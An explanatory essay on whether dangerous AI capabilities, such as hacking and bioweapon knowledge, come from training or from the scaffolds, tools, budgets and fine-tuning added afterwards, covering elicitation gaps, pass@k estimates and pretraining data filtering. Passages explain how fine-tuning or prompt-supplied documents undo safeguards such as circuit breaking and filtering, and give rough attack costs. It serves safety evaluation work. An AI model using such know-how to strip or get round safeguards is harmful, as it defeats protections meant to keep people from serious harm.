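# Are dangerous AI capabilities fixed in training or unlocked by the deployed system?

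## What is the disagreement about?

Dangerous capabilities are AI skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to develop a biological weapon, that could let someone cause serious harm. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it would offer the model only to a limited set of partners, largely because of the model's skill at hacking. AISLE, a firm that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, tried small, cheap models on some of the same flaws as Mythos. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat is the system, not the model".

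The wider disagreement is about where dangerous capabilities come from. Some people think training determines whether an AI system is dangerous, so the danger is fixed by release. Others think a good part of the danger comes later, from the software, tools, documents, computing time and further training that people add to a finished model.

### From training to a working system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into more text. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same as people use the model, unless someone trains it further.

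The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works.

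One training run can produce several versions of a model, and the company chooses which to release. Anthropic, for example, tested snapshots of Mythos Preview from different points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

Next, developers build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A deployed system here means a model plus everything people attach to it, including its permissions, computing budget and users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. Both sides can cite this finding as support, because post-training changes the model's weights and extra computation does not.

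By itself, a model only produces text. Software called a scaffold, or harness, lets it open files, run programs and carry its work from one query to the next. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model becomes an agent only when a harness supplies at least a memory and some tools. A tool here means any program the model can call, such as a search engine or a command line.

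Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an ordinary example. A programmer asks it to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffold combines this request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to the model as a prompt. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the result (three failures) to the text, and queries the model again. The model then requests the faulty file and the test file, and the scaffold supplies their contents. The model's third reply contains an edit and a request to rerun the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in a sentence and contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

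OpenAI's coding agent works the same way, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains. Each new query contains the conversation so far, including the results of earlier actions, so the prompt keeps growing. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so when the text nears that limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The summary can leave out instructions from early in the job.

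The weights were identical in all four passes of the bug fix, and only the text given to the model changed. If the programmer had capped the run at two turns, it would have stopped before the edit, and the same weights would have failed the task. The programmer can also affect the result by changing how much the model reasons before each action, forbidding certain tools, or giving the model access to a project's documentation. Researchers therefore distinguish latent capability, the best that given weights can achieve within a stated range of scaffolds, tools and budgets, from effective capability, which is what one particular system achieves.

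Models use the same loop for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes placing the model in a sealed-off environment with a program and its source code, asking it in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and letting it experiment.

### Open weights and hosted access

Who can choose the scaffold, tools and budget depends on how the developer releases the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API). API users can still write their own scaffold, attach tools and pay for as much computation as they can afford. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples). But every request passes through the developer's service, which lets the developer log or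 block it, or close the user's account.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, which shows how much the system around a model can vary while the weights stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the launch came less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for the earlier Mythos Preview. The public product, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's own tests the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around them.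 Anthropic later suspended access to both products and then restored it.

No developer can do that with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such a release as irreversible. Download sites can remove their copies, but people who already have the weights can keep them and pass them on. They can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and fine-tune it to remove its refusals or to improve it at a harmful task. If the developer fixes a flaw, users don't have to adopt the fix. The developer therefore has to anticipate what others will build around the model before releasing it, rather than respond afterward as the developer of a hosted model can.

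### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "fixed in training" runs together at least three claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

The origin claim is that no surrounding system can get a model to do something for which training gave it no basis. The claim covers only the model's own share of the work, since a scaffold could contain a finished program that does the whole job without the model's help. It also doesn't require that anyone meant to teach the skill. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability "emerged" from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the skill originated in training even though no part of the training aimed at it. It is harder to say what counts as a "basis". A model may be able to use a fact it has never encountered when a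 search tool supplies the page, and it is not obvious whether to credit the result to the search or to training, which gave the model the ability to read and apply the page.

According to the ceiling claim, no one will later get more ability from a model than testers measured at release. This could be wrong because the testers used a poor scaffold or too small a budget and missed something the weights could already do. It could also be wrong because someone later fine-tunes the model, which changes the weights that were tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment often seem to err in the opposite direction, overstating how useful a system will be in practice.

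The ranking claim is that when one deployed system outperforms another, the difference comes mainly from the weights. Fort's remark about the moat contradicts this claim, at least for cybersecurity, but not the origin claim.

The ranking claim is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks and see whether the choice of model or the choice of harness changes the scores more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls for at least two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, execution environment and stopping rules throughout. For each model m, the harness variance HV(m) is the variance of that model's average score across harnesses. For each harness h, the model variance MV(h) is the variance of the scores across models in that harness. The ranking claim holds for that set of systems if HV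 is typically much smaller than MV. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, also separates out the interaction between model and harness, meaning the extent to which a harness suits some models better than others.

The answer depends heavily on which systems are compared. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in five widely used harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average success ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The models range from weak to strong, and in the published scores for all 12, the model variance is about twenty times the harness variance, which appears to strongly support the ranking claim. Among the three leaders, whose averages lie within 1.1 points of each other, the harness variance is about twice the model variance. Anthropic's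 Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost ten points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the Claude Code harness, but three points lower in OpenClaw.

The experiment is limited in two ways. Koc and colleagues used each harness as shipped, so the results do not cover scaffolds that experts have built for one purpose, which are the kind AISLE has in mind. Developers also post-train their models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note, so a model may work well with a harness because of its training. This may partly explain why OpenAI's two leading models score nine or ten points lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

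One can accept the origin claim and reject the other two. Suppose that at release a model completes some difficult task on 2% of attempts. A year later, someone runs the same weights 200 times, with a checking program that reliably recognises a success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The ceiling claim is then false for this model, because the 2% rate did not limit what a user could achieve with repeated attempts. The ranking claim also fails if a rival model with better weights succeeds on 30% of attempts but its system allows only one. The origin claim still holds, because all 200 attempts would have failed if training had left the chance of success at exactly zero.

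One of the ceiling and ranking claims can also be true while the other is false. If every new scaffold raised all models' scores by the same amount, the weights would still explain which system scored highest, but every score from release day would be out of date.

### Acting on training, on release or on use

Which of these claims is true affects where a developer or a government should intervene. If the origin claim is true in a strong form, and a dangerous skill depends on an identifiable part of the training data, then leaving that part out would protect against every later scaffold. The case for leaving data out is weaker when the skill comes from general ability. Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them, and no developer will want to remove those improvements.

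The ceiling claim matters most for decisions about release. If it is true, a developer can learn what it is about to release by testing the model carefully beforehand. If it is false, the developer has to leave a margin for later improvements and test again as they appear. This is a nuisance and an expense for a hosted model, but much worse for an open-weight model, because a later test may reveal a danger when nobody can withdraw the model.

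The ranking claim bears on whether withholding a few of the strongest models achieves much. If weights account for most of the difference between systems, withholding those models keeps most of the dangerous capability from the public until someone else trains an equal. If a skilled team can make up the difference with a cheap model and a good scaffold, restriction mainly inconveniences people without such a team, and there is more to gain from controlling use and fixing the software that attackers would target. Anthropic has tried more than one approach. It withheld a model in April 2026, released a successor with classifiers in June, and in October opened three tiers of access with fewer blocks for qualifying security professionals, according to its *Project Glasswing* page (2026).

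## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it has not shown?

A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a poor scaffold or too little time. Telling these cases apart requires more exact definitions of effective and latent capability.

Let P(w, s, b) be the success rate on some task of weights w, inside surrounding system s, with budget b. The surrounding system is everything attached to the weights, such as the scaffold, prompts, tools and documents. The budget can be in tokens, hours or dollars. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, likewise treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure in a 2026 review of capability metrics. P(w, s, b) is the effective capability of one deployed system. Latent capability is the highest value P reaches over a stated set of surrounding systems S and all budgets up to a limit B:

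L(w; S, B) = max P(w, s, b), for s in S and b ≤ B

If testers used a system s₀ from that set and a budget b₀ within the limit, the elicitation gap is the amount they missed:

gap = L(w; S, B) − P(w, s₀, b₀)

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, gives a large example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses around the same model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. If S contains just these two harnesses, a tester who used only the standard one would have missed about 37 points. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000, so a bigger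 budget doesn't explain the difference.

Journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The Next Web pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own coverage had made the same mistake. Gringras and Salahshoor argue in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration.

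Nobody can run every system in a large S, so in practice testing gives only a lower bound on latent capability. It would help if the gap between that bound and the latent capability reliably shrank as models improved, but *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found no such rule. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, then ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, varied by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. This excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the difference. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the scaffolds' structure may not account for all of the variation.

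### Which surrounding systems should count?

If S includes every program anyone could write, then for any task with a known answer, every model "has" the capability and L no longer depends on the weights. This is because someone can write a scaffold that supplies the answer. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) released a harness that scores 100% on all the benchmark's public games by replaying human play. The replay needs nothing from the model, so it would work just as well with one that produces random text.

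Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define a system's absolute capabilities as what it could do given "any hypothetical set of available affordances", where affordances are resources such as internet access. Read literally, those resources could include a file of answers. They also define two narrower terms: contextual capabilities are what the system can do with the resources it has now, and reachable capabilities also include what it could do with resources it could obtain starting from its current ones.

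Restricting S to methods known at the time creates a different problem. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, appeared in a 2022 paper and raised the scores of models that already existed. Under this definition, those models' latent capability went up although their weights stayed the same. That sounds odd if, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts it, capabilities have "some absolute limit" and a system's resources affect how close it gets to that limit. If S also included methods nobody has invented yet, latent capability would be a fixed property of the weights, but nobody could measure it at release.

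Either convention works if people state which one they are using. For a release decision, the useful S probably contains the systems that people could plausibly build while the model is still in use, so estimating latent capability is partly forecasting. The ceiling claim then amounts to a prediction that none of those systems will score higher than the model already has in testing.

Testers have good reason to bar scaffolds that contain solutions to the test tasks. They can enforce this by freezing the scaffold first and then using tasks its builders haven't seen. In an experiment with Duke University that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness evidently contained much of the solution to the first game.

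The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard originally also excluded harnesses with strategies for this type of game in general, because it was meant to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. That rule would be a mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal group can build a scaffold specialised for hacking, and an attack does the same damage whether the ingenuity came from the model or the group.

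*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes testing systems without their scaffolds. In its hypothetical example, two systems each score 80% at retrieving facts. Without its scaffold, one falls to 20%, so the scaffold was inflating the score. The other falls only to 65%, so the scaffold was adding to an ability the model already had. This test is again more informative about the model than about danger, since an attacker has no reason to remove the scaffold.

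Another option is to count the cost of building the scaffold against the budget. METR recommends counting all costs of a run, including any experiments it requires, and the same reasoning applies to the labour of building the scaffold. A scaffold that contains the answer would then be expensive unless the answer was easy to find, in which case the model wasn't adding much anyway.

### What would happen if the model tried

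Philosophers have long debated what it means to say that a person can do something. Harding and Sharadin apply this debate to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts, filters and most other scaffolding as background conditions. They think most researchers hold that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. That is close to the maximum over S, with a threshold for "reliably".

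They object that a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A correct answer that the model memorised in training is no evidence either. So on their account, a model has a capability if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. As shorthand, they say the model would succeed if it "tried", without assuming that models have intentions.

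Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The model's output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. This gives a principled reason to exclude the replay harness, whose moves would stay the same if someone altered the game. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so researchers may have to look inside the model instead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on their account in describing what a capability is.

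The analysis is especially useful for dangerous skills, because models often refuse harmful tasks. A refusal doesn't count as a failure, because the model hasn't attempted the task. On this account, training a model to refuse usually makes it try less often but leaves the capability in place. A perfect content filter would likewise stop the deployed system from doing harm without removing the capability from the model inside it.

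The question is harder to answer if training works so well that no prompt can make the model try. Most people would then say the capability is gone, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible fix, which is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning the model has a real probability of producing it.

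### Competence and performance

Linguists draw a related distinction, which goes back to Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a speaker knows, and performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. English speakers fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should also distinguish performance from competence in machines. He cites babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently expect things to fall and just have poor motor control. Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one sign language, but it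 still failed to learn the grammar.

Firestone found cases of both kinds in image recognition. Some networks labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This looked like a bizarre error, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given similar lists tended to choose the same labels more often than chance. In another study, nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no comparable explanation for their failure.

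In these terms, elicitation means removing constraints on performance. It is less clear whether a given piece of added equipment removes a constraint or supplies the competence itself.

Suppose a model can explain 5 in 100 crashes of large programs from the source code alone, and 90 in 100 with a debugger, which pauses a program partway through and shows what its memory holds. Its latent capability is at least 90% if S includes debuggers, and may be as low as 5% if S does not. The definition is clear, but it gives no reason to prefer one S over the other.

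On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the model has the capability because its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions. The explanation should change if a tester plants a different fault, and stay the same if the tester only renames the program's variables. A product without a debugger would still lack what Harding and Sharadin call the deployment-specific ability.

On the competence view, whether the model had the capability depends on why it failed without the debugger. The source code may not have shown what was in memory when the program crashed, or the model may have lost track after thousands of steps, as a listener does in a nested sentence. Either would be a constraint on performance. If the model couldn't make sense of the memory contents even when it saw them, it would lack the competence, and a debugger wouldn't help.

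If an automatic analyser replaces the debugger and prints the explanation, the model can answer by copying it. The answers still change with the fault and remain correct after the renaming, so those two checks no longer separate explaining a crash from copying an explanation. A tester would have to give the model a wrong explanation and see whether it notices. Real tools lie somewhere between these cases. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that can't add six-digit numbers but can find a calculator online, which makes six-digit addition a reachable capability. Anyone who needs the sum can get it from the model, even if it would be more natural to call the model competent at using calculators than at arithmetic.

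The model may also build the tool itself. A third harness let Astra run its own code, and ARC Prize saw it write maze solvers and other programs for individual games. S then needs to include only a place to run code, which makes the case for crediting the model much stronger. ARC Prize still described those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### One success in 500 tries

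So far "reliably" has gone without a number. Programmers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with success rate p, as in the earlier case of 200 attempts at 2%:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore make n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute:

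estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Averaging the result over the problems gives the benchmark score. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula is simpler, but Chen and colleagues show that it gives a biased estimate.

Suppose a model solves one task once in 500 tries. Its estimated pass@1 is 1/500, or 0.2%. For pass@100, the estimator gives 20%, while the simpler formula gives about 18%. The estimator can't give pass@1000, which needs at least 1,000 attempts. Extrapolating with the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

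That 86% is very uncertain because it comes from a single success. A 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so pass@1000 could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%. Even zero successes in 500 tries wouldn't rule out the capability, since a model with a true success rate of 0.6% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

What happened in the other 499 runs also matters. If the model refused in all of them, it succeeded the only time it tried, and under the conditional analysis it may be quite good at the task, though one attempt is weak evidence. If it tried and failed in all of them, it is bad at the task, and the question is whether a 0.2% success rate counts as having the capability.

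With unlimited attempts, any success rate above zero would count as a capability, even that of a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a program has about a 1 in 10^470 chance of producing one particular 100-token answer, so it would not succeed within any realistic budget B. A thousand attempts by a language model, however, may be well within budget.

Repeated attempts are only useful if someone can find a correct one. A thousand tries at 0.2% produce two correct answers on average, but a user who can't recognise them and picks at random still has only a 0.2% chance of being right. Chen and colleagues measured how much the method of choosing matters, using Codex-S on 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7%. When they generated 100 attempts and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token,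 the score rose to 44.5%. Picking an attempt that passed the problem's automatic tests raised it to 77.5%. METR also cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which common ways of choosing among answers without an automatic check stopped improving after several hundred samples.

A checking program is part of the surrounding system. The model in the example therefore has an effective capability of about 86% in a system that makes 1,000 attempts and checks them, and 0.2% in a system that picks one attempt blindly. Whether the model "has" the capability depends on whether S includes a checker that fits within the budget. If an attempt costs $1 and a check costs one cent, the expected cost of a confirmed success is 500 × $1.01, or $505. If each check requires $1,000 of laboratory work, the expected cost is about $500,000.

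Hacking attempts are often easy to check, because an attacker can run an exploit against a private copy of the target software and see whether it works. Checking a biological procedure may take materials, equipment and weeks of skilled work, so a model's low success rate gives more protection there. A low success rate also gives more protection when failures have consequences. For example, an attacker without a private copy may alert the defenders with each failed attempt on a live network.

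## Can a dangerous capability be left out in pretraining?

A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by removing the relevant documents before training starts. This method, called pretraining data filtering, is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose users can disable most other safeguards.

The developer defines the hazardous topic, usually with a written description or a set of example documents. Software rates how closely every document in the training data matches the topic, and the developer removes those rated above some threshold. The developer then trains one model from scratch on the remaining data and a second model in the same way on the unfiltered data. When both are tested, the first model should score low on the hazardous topic and the same as the second on ordinary subjects.

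Scoring is hard because hazardous documents are rare and look much like harmless ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of 400 million documents is hazardous. A classifier that catches 95% of them still leaves 2,000 in the data. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it removes about four million of them, probably including many ordinary medical documents. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones.

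### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to leave out knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are fairly harmless and stand in for knowledge that would be dangerous to publish.

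The full filter used by O'Brien and colleagues has two stages. The first flags any training document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The second is a small classifier that evaluates each flagged document as a whole. About 92% of documents never reached the classifier, which used less than 1% as much computation as training did. For their strictest model, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

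Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, or on 53 academic subjects outside biology.

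*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports a much smaller effect. The researchers removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge, science, code, prose and mathematics did not fall significantly.

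One likely reason for the difference is that Chen, Tucker and colleagues chose a threshold that did not reduce performance on other tasks, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data. Anthropic's models also had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Both of their scores are below the 46% that always picking the longest answer would earn on the biology questions, so some of the remaining 5.8 points could come from guessing.

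The Anthropic team also found that a classifier that does well in testing can still filter training data poorly. They built six kinds of classifier and tried them on test documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of the topic, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. When they used it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

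Outsiders know little about how companies filter the data for their commercial models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that all the big laboratories could do this, but that they are too secretive for anyone to know whether they do.

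### Fine-tuning and documents in the prompt

Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The two worked about equally well on ordinary tests. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Apparently circuit breaking had only hidden knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

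The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list. This training ran for about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood it better than any alternative. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

That isn't much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such a collection would speed up relearning.

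Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because the questions required little more than reading comprehension, which the models had learned from ordinary text. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

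O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the abstract without the model's help. That is a fair point about these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is weaker for tasks that require combining many papers a novice couldn't follow.

### Removing hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Moonshot's in-house test, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the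 released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

Unlike the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, this change came after the original pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had noticed hacking skill rising steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security content in the mid-training data, which is selected data used between pretraining and post-training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks, but whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was still in the weights.

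The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Allowing three attempts makes the two versions look more alike. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 90.5% success rate within three attempts would mean about 54% on a single attempt, and 81% would mean about 43%.

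The test may also be very small. Constantin gives a fourth score, 85.7% for a DeepSeek model, and all four scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of 21 (19, 17, 18 and 7). If so, Moonshot's model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be luck. The improvement over K3, from seven tasks to 17, is much too large to be luck.

Outside tests also show a large improvement. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, a security benchmark, K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro scored 95%. On the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to measure how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, the score rose from 41% to 64%. Over the same period, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general command-line work, rose from 13% to 67%.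 These results show that a model can get much better at security work while its developer is trying to hold that skill back, but they can't show how much the removal reduced that skill, because no unfiltered version was tested for comparison.

### Facts and general skill

A natural explanation for the contrast is that filtering works when the danger lies in specific facts and works poorly when it follows from a general skill. The result of one laboratory experiment may appear in only a few documents. A model that wasn't trained on them can't deduce the result, just as a doctor can't deduce which of two similar drugs did better in a trial. But finding and exploiting a software flaw requires reading code, guessing what is wrong and testing the guess. Models learn to do this from millions of ordinary programming documents, and a company couldn't remove them all and still have a coding model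 to sell. This explanation fits Anthropic's account of Mythos, which attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

Filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out biology. Both Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss these results, suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not a tendency such as rudeness, which doesn't depend on such knowledge. Their hypothesis doesn't settle whether filtering can remove the ability to hack, which is neither a fact nor a tendency.

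The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it well because they differ in much more than subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot removed data late in training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed it from the beginning. Moonshot also gave its model the source code and a hint during testing. This is closer to asking a biology question with the abstract supplied, and the filtered biology models also did well when they were given the abstract.

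The distinction between facts and skills probably applies better to individual tasks than to whole fields. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues say that a real biological threat may require other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images. Someone whose experiment fails also needs help working out why, and a model may be able to provide that from ordinary biology. Hacking, in turn, can depend on facts, such as the undocumented behaviour of a particular industrial controller.

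A fairer test would be to pretrain one model on all the usual programming text but no security material, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If the explanation is right, the filtered model should do badly on questions about security facts but exploit flaws nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it has the source code. If the filtered model programmed just as well but remained poor at exploitation, even after further training on general coding, the explanation would be wrong for hacking.

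Kimi K3 itself may be an example. It did well on general benchmarks, but in a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, the US standards agency NIST found it well behind the leading models at developing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Moonshot trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have included a lot of programming but little hacking. If K3 was trained this way, general programming skill was not enough to make it a good hacker.

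The allegation is unproven, though, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes K3's weakness less to missing security knowledge than to unreliability over long tasks. K3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation better. Moonshot added a great deal of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and removed the security material, yet the model's score on exploits more than doubled.

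In biology, a larger filtered model that worked out the missing answers from textbook science would be evidence against the explanation. A model with 6.9 billion weights is too weak to do much of that, so the success of *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to the strongest models. Some facts can't be deduced however well a model reasons, because people learned them only by experiment. But a sufficiently capable model may be able to deduce part of what now counts as hazardous knowledge.

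### What filtering means for the origin claim

The *Deep Ignorance* results support a modest form of the origin claim, that a model can't do something for which training gave it no basis. Without the documents, the filtered models scored at chance. With an abstract in the prompt, the same models could answer, so the only basis they needed from training was the ability to read, which no developer is going to filter out.

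The stronger claim is that leaving out part of the pretraining data would protect against every later scaffold. For hazardous biology, that protection fails once a scaffold supplies the missing text. For hacking, nobody has yet identified a part of the data whose removal takes away most of the skill. Moonshot's experiment doesn't rule out such a part, because K3's pretraining data may have contained it.

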